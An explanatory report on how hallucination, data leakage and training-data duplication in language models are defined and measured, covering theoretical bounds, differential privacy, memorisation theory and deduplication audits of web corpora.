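# Measuring hallucination, data leakage and training-data duplication in generative AI

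## What the three measures count, and what a mitigation owner is

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code on request. Those that produce text run on large language models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Their output is fluent and often correct, but it also contains false statements in the same tone as true ones, occasionally a private detail, and sometimes whole passages of the training text.

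A hallucination test checks a model's answers for falsehoods, or for claims that a given source does not support. A data leakage test checks whether the model outputs sensitive information. A duplication count records how many times the same passage occurs in the training data. Repetition links the three, because a model has little to go on for a fact that occurs once but can store a passage almost whole when it occurs thousands of times.

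### How a model learns from text

Training begins with a program that splits the text into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Even older collections are large. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4, a public set of web pages, holds 360 million documents averaging 486 tokens each. That makes about 175 billion tokens.

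The model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to assign a probability to each token that might follow a stretch of text. In pretraining, the first stage, the training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across the whole collection of training text. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, give an example in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). After the words "The dog barked at the", a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same weights further, often to reduce false statements.

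To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt generally yields the same output. More often it picks at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next. A single run of a test can therefore miss a fault that a hundred runs would expose.

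This procedure doesn't store documents the way a database does. Even the people who build a model typically cannot say where in it a particular piece of text is held. But every copy of a passage adjusts the weights in the same direction, and these adjustments add up.

### Three items in the training data

The following three items are invented. A local history site mentions a retired schoolteacher's birthday once. A plumber's private phone number appears on forty pages of old club directories. A standard software licence appears at the top of several thousand code files.

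The birthday adjusts the model once, and only slightly, while all the other dates in the collection adjust it too. Those other dates teach the model what a birthday looks like but almost nothing about this one, so when asked for it, the model is likely to give a well-formed wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's own birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. The safe response would have been an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that, under stated assumptions, pretraining makes errors on such one-off facts unavoidable.

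A passage's repetition count is the number of times training passes over it. The phone number's count is forty, or eighty if training goes through the collection twice. After that many repetitions, the model may give the right digits a far higher probability than any others when they follow the plumber's name. The licence's count is in the thousands, and the model can continue it from the opening line to the end, predicting nearly every token with high probability.

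| Item | Hallucination test | Data leakage test | Duplication count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday, mentioned once | Registers a wrong date | Registers a correct date, if it is private | One copy |
| Phone number, on 40 pages | Nothing, if the digits are right | Registers the number | Up to 40 copies |
| Licence, in thousands of files | Nothing, if the text is right | Nothing: the text is public | Thousands of copies |

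A single score would work badly for the phone number. Disclosing the number does harm because it is accurate, so a test that rewards correct answers would give the model credit for disclosing it.

The "up to" in the table also matters. Lee and colleagues ran two searches for duplicates, one for identical runs of at least 50 tokens and one for whole documents that are nearly the same. The first search will find a long contact notice shared by the forty pages. But if the pages mention the number in forty different sentences, both searches will miss the repetition, even though the model has trained on the digits forty times.

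### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

A hallucination, broadly defined, is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model produces. The definition in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* covers only "plausible but false statements". *Grounding* is the degree to which a given source supports every claim in an output, so a true output can still be badly grounded. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a user supplies a document that dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model correctly answers 1998, contradicting the document.

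Some researchers would drop falsehood from the definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and calls correctness about the world "factuality". Suppose a model's training data stops in September 2023, and a user asks in December 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the 2024 Games. Under this definition, though, the answer isn't a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. The distinction is useful in practice because new information would fix the Olympics answer, while preventing fabricated answers requires a model that abstains.

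This is hard to check, because an outsider can seldom look into a model's training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. The terms are not settled either. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how one survey replaced the older terms "intrinsic" (at odds with the input) and "extrinsic" (going beyond it) with "faithfulness" and "factuality", and how the older terms then returned with new meanings. Practitioners' guides mostly use "hallucination" for both ideas. IBM's catalogue of risks, described by Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), does this. So does the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, which includes output that is wrong about universal facts or about specific sources such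 as company policies. The broad usage works well enough if each test specifies what it compares the answers with.

A test also has to specify its denominator. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its *hallucination rate* is 30% of all questions, 33% of the questions it attempted, or 75% of the questions it did not answer correctly. All three figures describe the same behaviour, so 30% on one test and 75% on another don't show which model hallucinates more unless both tests use the same denominator.

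### Stored in the weights, or reproduced in the output

*Memorisation* is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights. *Extraction* is the reproduction of that text in the model's output, word for word or nearly so. Some writers use "extraction" only for deliberate attempts to obtain the text, and "regurgitation" when the model reproduces it unasked. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model must have memorised any training text it reproduces. However, it may also have memorised text that it fails to reproduce.

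Lemley and Cooper report that a few words from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel were enough to make Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, produce a nearly exact copy of the book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced only new prose in a similar style. This does not prove that the weights hold none of Kadrey's sentences, because another prompt might have extracted some. In a commercial product, a filter may also block text that the underlying model would have reproduced.

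Apparent extraction can mislead in the opposite way. A chatbot that repeats a sentence from its prompt has only followed an instruction, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" may appear in English prose by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual safeguard as a minimum match of 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. Another safeguard is a *negative control*, which runs the same test on text the model cannot have seen to show how often it gives a false alarm. The licence is well over 50 tokens long, but the phone number is too short to meet that minimum, so a test for it needs some other guard against coincidence.

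*Membership inference* tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data without needing the model to reproduce it, for instance from the probability the model assigns to it. For some records, membership alone is sensitive. Learning that a person's file was among a particular clinic's records can reveal something about them even if nobody recovers any of its contents.

### Where leaked data comes from

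Data leakage is the disclosure of sensitive information. The information can come from the training data by way of the model's weights, as the plumber's number does, or from material that an application can reach while it runs. Many applications search a company's documents for passages relevant to a question and paste them into the prompt, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Others can open customer records or email.

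A hardware shop's chatbot could also give a stranger the plumber's number from the shop's customer database, even if the model's weights don't contain it. Retraining the model without the forty directory pages would not prevent this leak, and locking the database would not prevent the leak from training data. IMDA concludes that no generic public benchmark can cover leakage from applications, because the sensitive data differ from one application to the next.

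In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. They found that 92% dealt with either the memorisation of training data or the cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% or less covered leaks through AI agents and retrieved documents, along with two kinds of misuse in which a model infers or gathers facts about a person. These figures measure research effort, not how often each kind of leak occurs. Chats can also become training data. By Mireshghallah and Li's account of the large providers' terms in autumn 2025, consumers' conversations were used for training unless the user opted out, so a number typed into a chat one year could be in a model's weights the next.

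Computer scientists also use "data leakage" to mean that test questions have slipped into the training data. Bang and colleagues use the phrase this way when they explain why their test generates new questions each time. "Contamination" is a less confusing name for this problem, which makes a model look better than it is but doesn't harm anyone's privacy.

### When repetition does harm

A duplicate is a passage that occurs more than once in the training data, and a near-duplicate is a copy with small changes. For example, Lee and colleagues found two flight advertisements in C4 that were identical apart from details such as the cities, the dates and the number of flights a week. Neither advertisement is false or private. Duplication is a property of a collection of text, and a high count is not in itself a fault.

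Repetition is often useful. Language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and Kalai and colleagues point out that capitals all appear repeatedly in the training data. Much of that repetition is the same fact in different words, which a search for duplicate passages would not find.

Lee and colleagues measured several harmful effects of duplication. Their models, small by current standards, copied training text in over 1% of the tokens they produced without any prompt, and removing duplicates made such copying about ten times rarer. Duplicates also waste computation, because the same words are processed again during training. Removing them made the collections up to 19% smaller, and models trained on the smaller collections predicted text just as well. Duplicates can also make test scores less reliable. One 61-word passage about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4's training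 portion and 61 times in the portion set aside for checking the model, so a model could score well on those 61 examples from memory.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models trained on deduplicated text memorise less, but noted that "duplicate" has several valid definitions and that a search based on only one of them will miss some copies.

### Who could own the fix

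A *mitigation owner* is the person or organisation assigned to reduce a measured risk and answerable for the result. The nearest standard term is "risk owner", from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry reproduces the ISO definition, a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The State of Tennessee's *Key ERM Terms & Definitions* uses the same words. An owner needs both accountability and authority, so a tester who discovers that a chatbot gives out phone numbers does not own the problem without the power to change the chatbot.

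The faults described above have four main candidates for mitigation owner, and each controls something different. The data team chooses and cleans the training text, so it can remove the thirty-nine surplus copies of the directory page. The *information owner* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a similar role, that of an official with authority over specified information and responsibility for the controls on its collection, use and disposal. The model provider builds the model and can retrain its weights or adjust them in post-training. An application developer writes the instructions around the model, connects it to documents and installs filters. The deployer puts the model to use in an application and decides who may use it and for what.

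These roles overlap, and organisations do not always say who fills them. The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, under which providers describe how they allocate responsibility for "systemic" risks. The chapter treats firms that later modify a model or build on it as separate parties. A large AI company may be the data team, provider, developer and deployer of its own chatbot. A bank that rents a model and builds a help desk on it is both developer and deployer, but has no say over which web pages the model was trained on.

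## Theory: how often a fact or record appears in training data

Kalai and colleagues proved in *Nature* in 2026, under simplifying assumptions, that a pretrained model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof relates the error rate to the share of facts that occur only once in the training text, which a data team could in principle count. For private records, the risk comes from duplication, because a leading formal guarantee of privacy weakens exponentially as the number of copies of a record increases.

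### Judging a statement and generating one

The proof starts with an easier task than writing, in which a program judges whether a plausible statement, such as a name with a birthday, is valid. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are chosen uniformly at random from all plausible errors. A program that guesses at random gets half of them wrong on average.

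This test works with any language model, because a language model assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible errors, the tester accepts a statement when the model assigns it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. For a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years), so the tester accepts any date with a probability above 1/364.

If the tester misjudges answers, the model will also write wrong ones. If the tester accepts a wrong date, the model must give that date a probability above 1/E. The E errors share half of the test equally, so the date makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The model therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

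The tester can also reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model's probabilities match actual frequencies, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance. Such a model also puts about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Each valid statement there receives at most 1/E, and valid statements are few compared with errors, so nearly all of that 30% goes to errors. The model's error rate is again about twice the 15% that the tester got wrong.

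Adding the two cases gives the theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ errors) − calibration gap

The first correction is small for birthdays, about half a percentage point, because there are two valid responses (the right date and an abstention) and 364 errors. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their combined share of the training text. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

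The theorem explains why models spell well but still invent dates. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to reject "Greatings" without having seen that error. No pattern distinguishes a person's birthday from the other 364 dates, so a model can't infer the birthday if it wasn't in the training data.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

Kalai and colleagues derive a number from this theorem by considering arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possibilities and unrelated to the answers to other questions.

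Training reveals nothing about an answer that never occurs in the training data, so Kalai and colleagues can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The date shown in the test is then random whether it is correct or an error, and no judge can do better than a coin toss on average for such questions. The misclassification rate is therefore at least half the probability that a question is new to the model. The theorem doubles this rate, which gives an error rate of roughly at least the whole probability.

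The remaining difficulty is that nobody can count facts that are missing from a sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate them, now known as the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It takes three steps:

1. Take a sample of N birthday mentions and pull one out at random. The person it concerns is absent from the rest of the sample only if that person was mentioned exactly once. The chance of this is the share of mentions that are one-offs, known as the singleton rate.
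2. Now draw a fresh mention from the same source. Its relation to the full sample is almost the same as the relation of the pulled-out mention to the rest. On average the two chances differ by at most 1/N.
3. The singleton rate therefore estimates the probability that the next question concerns somebody new.

The estimate is accurate for large samples. With a million examples, it is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability, according to the guarantee in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Substituting the singleton rate for the unknown probability gives the main result, that the hallucination rate is roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

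The theorem guarantees errors on facts missing from the training data, and facts that appear there once only indicate how many are missing. A sufficiently large model could store the schoolteacher's birthday after a single mention and still make all the guaranteed errors, because those concern people whose birthdays it never saw. In practice, a single small weight update often fails to store a fact, and any resulting errors add to the guaranteed minimum.

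### The birthday example

In Kalai and colleagues' example, the singleton rate is 20%, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. As a made-up illustration, suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday mentions. Of these, 20 million are of people mentioned once, and the other 80 million are of 2 million better-known people mentioned forty times each.

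The singleton rate is 20%, because 20 million of the 100 million mentions are of people who appear only once. Dividing by the 22 million people in the data instead would give 91% and greatly overstate the bound.

There is then about a 20% chance that a new question from the same source is about someone who is not in the data. A model that guesses a date for that person is right once in 365 times, so it gets about 19.95% of all questions wrong.

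The exact theorem subtracts a little more, to allow for an unlucky sample. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 million mentions and a perfectly calibrated model this is 20% − 0.55% − 1.46%, or about 18.0%. The sampling term matters a good deal for smaller collections. With a million mentions the bound drops to 7.7%, and with ten thousand the term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is empty.

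Kalai and colleagues also give a procedure whose error rate is close to the minimum. It stores every answer in the training data and, for people whose answers are not there, spreads its guesses evenly over all dates. It abstains at exactly the rate found in the training data. In the example its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the bound could be raised only slightly.

For national capitals, by contrast, the singleton rate is close to zero, and the theorem then guarantees no errors at all.

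### What the bound assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. These assumptions make the model's task easier than it really is. They acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it does not hold.

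The assumption that facts have no pattern is more restrictive. A model that has never seen a particular Icelandic author's nationality may still infer it from the name. A whole web collection mixes guessable facts with arbitrary ones, so its singleton rate does not predict the model's hallucination rate.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy either. References to books and articles tend to recur across web pages and reading lists, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They illustrate this kind of fault with the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides this appears before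 the two words it uses. On an even mix of "her" and "his" sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often both appear in training.

The theorem extends an earlier one in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or abstention. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier relation on very simple models that choose each item in a film record from the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment used structured facts in a laboratory setting, so it supports the direction of the effect more than any particular figure for a commercial chatbot.

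Calibration is the assumption that matters most for whether hallucination is inevitable. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should correct the error. Later training can undo the calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

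Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the conclusion that hallucination is avoidable. But their counterexample is easy to check. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions these cover and output "I don't know" for the rest.

The bound allows for such a program because it subtracts the calibration gap. Suppose abstentions make up 5% of the answers in the training data and all of a model's answers. The model's calibration gap is 95 percentage points, and subtracting that from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative lower bound, which places no constraint on the hallucination rate. "Miscalibrated" here means only that the model's outputs occur at different rates than in its training text. Abstaining whenever its evidence is weak would make a model miscalibrated in this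 sense but more trustworthy.

The theorem therefore sets a minimum hallucination rate for pretrained models, but not for a finished product that can abstain. How much post-training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on developers' scoring rules, many of which reward guessing.

### Copies of a record and the privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence the output of a procedure. NIST, which has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The procedure must involve randomness, which engineers can introduce when training a language model, for example, by adding noise to the weight updates.

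A survey technique called randomised response shows how this works. Each participant secretly tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. They answer truthfully if it lands tails, but if it lands heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A participant whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for a participant whose true answer is "no". The true answer changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most three, so a single reply is only weak evidence of the true answer.

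The general definition compares two datasets that differ in one record. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs,

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Randomised response has δ = 0 and e^ε = 3, so its ε is about 1.1.

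The guarantee weakens with each copy of a record. If copies are added one at a time to a dataset that lacks the record, each addition changes one record, so it can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. Adding k copies can multiply that probability by at most e^(kε), so a guarantee of ε for one record is only a guarantee of kε for k copies.

With ε = 0.5, a single record can raise the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65. Ten copies of the record can raise it by a factor of at most e^5, about 148. An output that had a 0.1% probability without the record could therefore reach 0.165% with one copy and 14.8% with ten.

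The same arithmetic applies to a private birthday. If the training data never mentions it, a model that names a date gives the right one a probability of 1/365 on average. The table shows this probability multiplied by the permitted factor, with ε = 0.5 per record and δ = 0.

| Copies of the record | Effective ε | Limit on the probability ratio | Highest average probability of the right date |
|---|---|---|---|
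| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.45% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 41% |
| 12 | 6 | 403 | No limit |
| 40 | 20 | 485 million | No limit |

These are upper bounds. A model trained on twelve copies may still get the date wrong, but the guarantee no longer prevents it from being right every time. Experiments that vary repetition are needed to measure how quickly disclosure actually rises.

The failure allowance, δ, also grows. For k copies, it is at most k × e^((k−1)ε) times the original δ. With ten copies at ε = 0.5, that is about 900 times, so an allowance of one in a million becomes roughly one in 1,100.

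A published ε therefore means little unless the provider specifies what counts as one record. If each web page is a record, the plumber whose number appears on forty pages has no useful protection at ε = 0.5. The data team could delete thirty-nine of the pages before training, provided its search for duplicates finds them all. It could instead set ε at 0.0125 per page, so that forty pages add up to 0.5, but the extra noise would make the model less accurate. It could also define a record as everything that concerns one person. This is hard with web text, because other people write much of the text about a person and one page may name dozens of people.

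### Whether accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation

The table's first row shows a conflict between memorization and privacy. The best calibrated procedure in Kalai and colleagues' proof stores every answer it has seen, including birthdays mentioned only once, but a model with a strong privacy guarantee can hardly store those birthdays at all. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) showed that this conflict is not specific to current methods, at least for programs that sort examples into categories.

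His definition of memorisation concerns labels, the categories attached to training examples, and is narrower than the storage of text. It compares classifiers trained with a particular photograph in the data to classifiers trained without it, using many training runs for each group. The memorisation score is the rate at which the first group labels that photograph correctly, minus the rate for the second. If the rates are 95% with the photograph and 10% without, the score is 0.85, and the classifier has memorised the label.

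Feldman argues that a learner must memorise some useless outliers to achieve the lowest error. Suppose a set of n photographs of birds contains exactly one of a heron seen from behind. If such views make up about one in n of all bird photographs, more will turn up later and storing the label will help. If the view is so rare that another never appears, storing the label gains nothing. The learner can't tell the two cases apart from one example, so it has to store the label in both.

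This matters only if rare cases are numerous, as they are in a "long-tailed" collection, where a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds of example, 50,000 training examples and ten equally common labels. The frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common occurs half as often as the first. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

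Differential privacy reduces accuracy in this way. With ten equally likely labels, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, a private classifier can label a one-off example correctly at most 16.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The loss is also uneven between groups. In another of Feldman's calculations, limiting memorisation lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 examples and by about 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

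The theory has some experimental support. Feldman describes later work in which he and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorised examples in standard image collections and found that removing them from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts those findings as further support, but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

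A label is a single item, but a language model that reproduces a private letter has stored hundreds of tokens. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied a task closer to this case. A program predicts the next symbol in a sequence, which is a simplified version of what language models do. They proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy on this task must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the predictions. The reason resembles Feldman's. A single example of a kind doesn't show which details will recur, so the learner has to keep them all. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorisation necessary in certain mathematical settings where only one relevant example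 is available.

This result is the closest the theory comes to describing language models, but a considerable gap remains. Brown and colleagues assume that different kinds of example are independent of one another, which they acknowledge greatly simplifies natural language. A model trained on a thousand condolence letters can predict fairly well which parts of the next one will be conventional. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without the assumption, but have not proved them. In some of their tasks, the amount a learner must store also declines as examples accumulate.

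The proof by itself does not show that an attacker with limited computing power could recover the examples from the model. Brown and colleagues recovered one-off examples from small classifiers trained on artificial data, which are much easier targets than a large language model.

The theorems apply only to learners with close to the best possible accuracy, and a provider may decide that a private person's birthday is not worth getting right. A deployed model can also abstain or look up a rare fact in a document, whereas Feldman's classifier must always answer from what it learned in training. His argument gives good reason to expect that training for accuracy alone will push a model towards storing rare material, but it does not establish that a useful assistant must hold private records in its weights.

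*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's work and suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. A blanket limit on memorisation could therefore reduce accuracy on inputs absent from the training data, as well as on the rare examples themselves.

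## Audits of training data: counting duplicates

Differential privacy weakens with every copy of a record, so a data team that relies on it needs to know how many copies its collection contains. A billion documents make about 500 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so data teams use faster searches, usually to delete the duplicates they find. Their published figures on these deletions are the main evidence of how repetitive training data is.

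### Identical documents and shared passages

The simplest search for duplicates computes a hash of each document, a short number that a fixed formula derives from the text. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program only looks for repeated hashes. This finds a web page that a crawler saved twelve times, but not a copy with a new date at the bottom, since even a one-character change almost always produces a different hash.

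Hashing smaller pieces of text catches only some duplicates. C4 was deduplicated by hashing each paragraph, and RealNews, a collection of news articles, by hashing the first 100 characters of each article. Lee and colleagues still found many duplicates in both.

To find a passage inside otherwise different documents, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and built a *suffix array*. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, so the word "banana" has six. The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes:

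| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other. "Ana" and "anana" are neighbours that share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in "banana", at positions 4 and 2. The program reads down the list once and records neighbours whose shared opening is at least 50 tokens long. The work grows linearly with the length of the text. The list takes 8 bytes of memory per token, or about 1.4 terabytes for C4.

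### Estimating overlap with MinHash

Neither search works well on two flight advertisements that differ every few words. For these, a program cuts each document into *shingles*, overlapping runs of a few consecutive words, and measures how many the two documents share. If A and B are the two sets of shingles, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

which is the number of shingles found in both documents divided by the number found in either. "The club meets every Tuesday at noon" contains five three-word shingles. Changing "Tuesday" to "Friday" leaves two of them intact, so the two sentences share 2 of 8 shingles and overlap by 0.25. The same change in the middle of a 500-word page would leave an overlap of about 0.99.

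MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, estimates this overlap without comparing the full sets:

1. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document.
2. The smallest number in the two documents combined is equally likely to belong to any of their shingles. The documents have the same smallest number only if that shingle occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard overlap, s.
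3. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree is an estimate of s.
4. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and flags two documents if they agree on every number in at least one band. It can find such pairs by sorting, much as it finds identical hashes.

A given band agrees with probability s^r, so all b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of flagging a pair is therefore

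1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 20 bands of r = 5 values each, two documents with an overlap of 0.8 agree on any one band with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The probability that they agree on none of the 20 bands is 0.67^20, or about 0.0004, so the program flags the pair with probability 0.9996. At an overlap of 0.5, the probability of agreement on any one band is about 0.03, but having 20 bands raises the chance of a flag to about 0.47.

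So nearly half of the pairs that overlap by only 0.5 become candidate duplicates. Many data teams add a second check to discard them. For *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, the developers computed the exact overlap of each flagged pair and kept only pairs at 0.8 or above. Lee and colleagues counted the word-by-word edits needed to turn one document into the other.

The second check can't recover pairs that the first step missed, and the number missed depends on r and b. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web collection, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, give settings that lead to quite different results when put into the formula:

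| Settings | r | b | Flagged at overlap 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 | 20 | 47% | 97% | 99.96% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20 | 450 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% |
| *FineWeb2* | 8 | 14 | 5% | 56% | 92% |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 8 | 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% |

Finally, the program joins matching pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up together, even if A and C have little in common. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes one such group of 259,644 documents, in which standard text shared by many news sites had linked unrelated articles.

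### How much duplication audits have found

Lee and colleagues' audit of 2021 covered four English collections, whose creators had already removed some duplicates from at least two of them.

| Collection | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences of news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
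| Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The token figure for LM1B is low because nine in ten of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens, so the passage search can't match them even when they are identical. In C4, most groups of near-duplicates were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933.

Raw web data is far more repetitive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly saves much of the web. After filtering out spam and other unwanted pages, the developers had 38.7 billion documents. Hashing removed 67% of them, and MinHash removed 23% of the remainder. A suffix-array search for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes then removed 14% of the remaining text. Together, the three steps removed three in every four documents.

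*K2-V2* (2025), on another open model, describes a collection built largely from 99 Common Crawl sweeps. Exact matching removed only 8.6 billion of its 48.8 billion entries, less than a fifth, most likely because the developers ran this step within parts of the collection and left the other copies for a later search across the whole.

A program can find a duplicate only if it searches both copies. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that a full search of an Armenian collection of 5.8 million documents flagged 22.4% of them as surplus, while a search of a 1% sample with the same settings found duplicates among only 0.8%. If a page in the sample has one copy elsewhere in the collection, there is only about a 1% chance that the copy is also in the sample. An audit that searches only a small sample will therefore find few duplicates in almost any collection.

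The share of near-duplicates can rise as a dataset grows. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, examined DCLM-baseline, an open web collection whose creators had searched for duplicates only within separate portions. Near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version and 83% of a version built from twenty times as many web files.

A collection described as "deduplicated" can still hold many copies. FineWeb, another open web collection, was deduplicated within each Common Crawl sweep but not between sweeps. *Primus* (2025) extracted 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text from it, and only 0.23 billion remained after duplicates were removed across the whole extract. Merging collections also brings copies back. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that the Arabic portions of C4 and CulturaX, which separate teams built, share over 9 billion tokens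 of near-duplicate text.

Near-duplicates can change estimates of how much text exists in less widely used languages. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that its developers first estimated the supply of text originally written in Tamil at about 45 billion tokens, using exact matching. After searching for near-duplicates, they lowered the estimate to between 16 and 19 billion.

Duplication also varies with the source of the text. The procedure that flagged 22.4% of the Armenian collection, most of it news, removed only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. For the Polish historical texts, the figure was 0.225% of the data by size. Machine-generated text can contain far more duplication. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) found 272.6 million unique tokens in a synthetic medical collection of 2.51 billion tokens.

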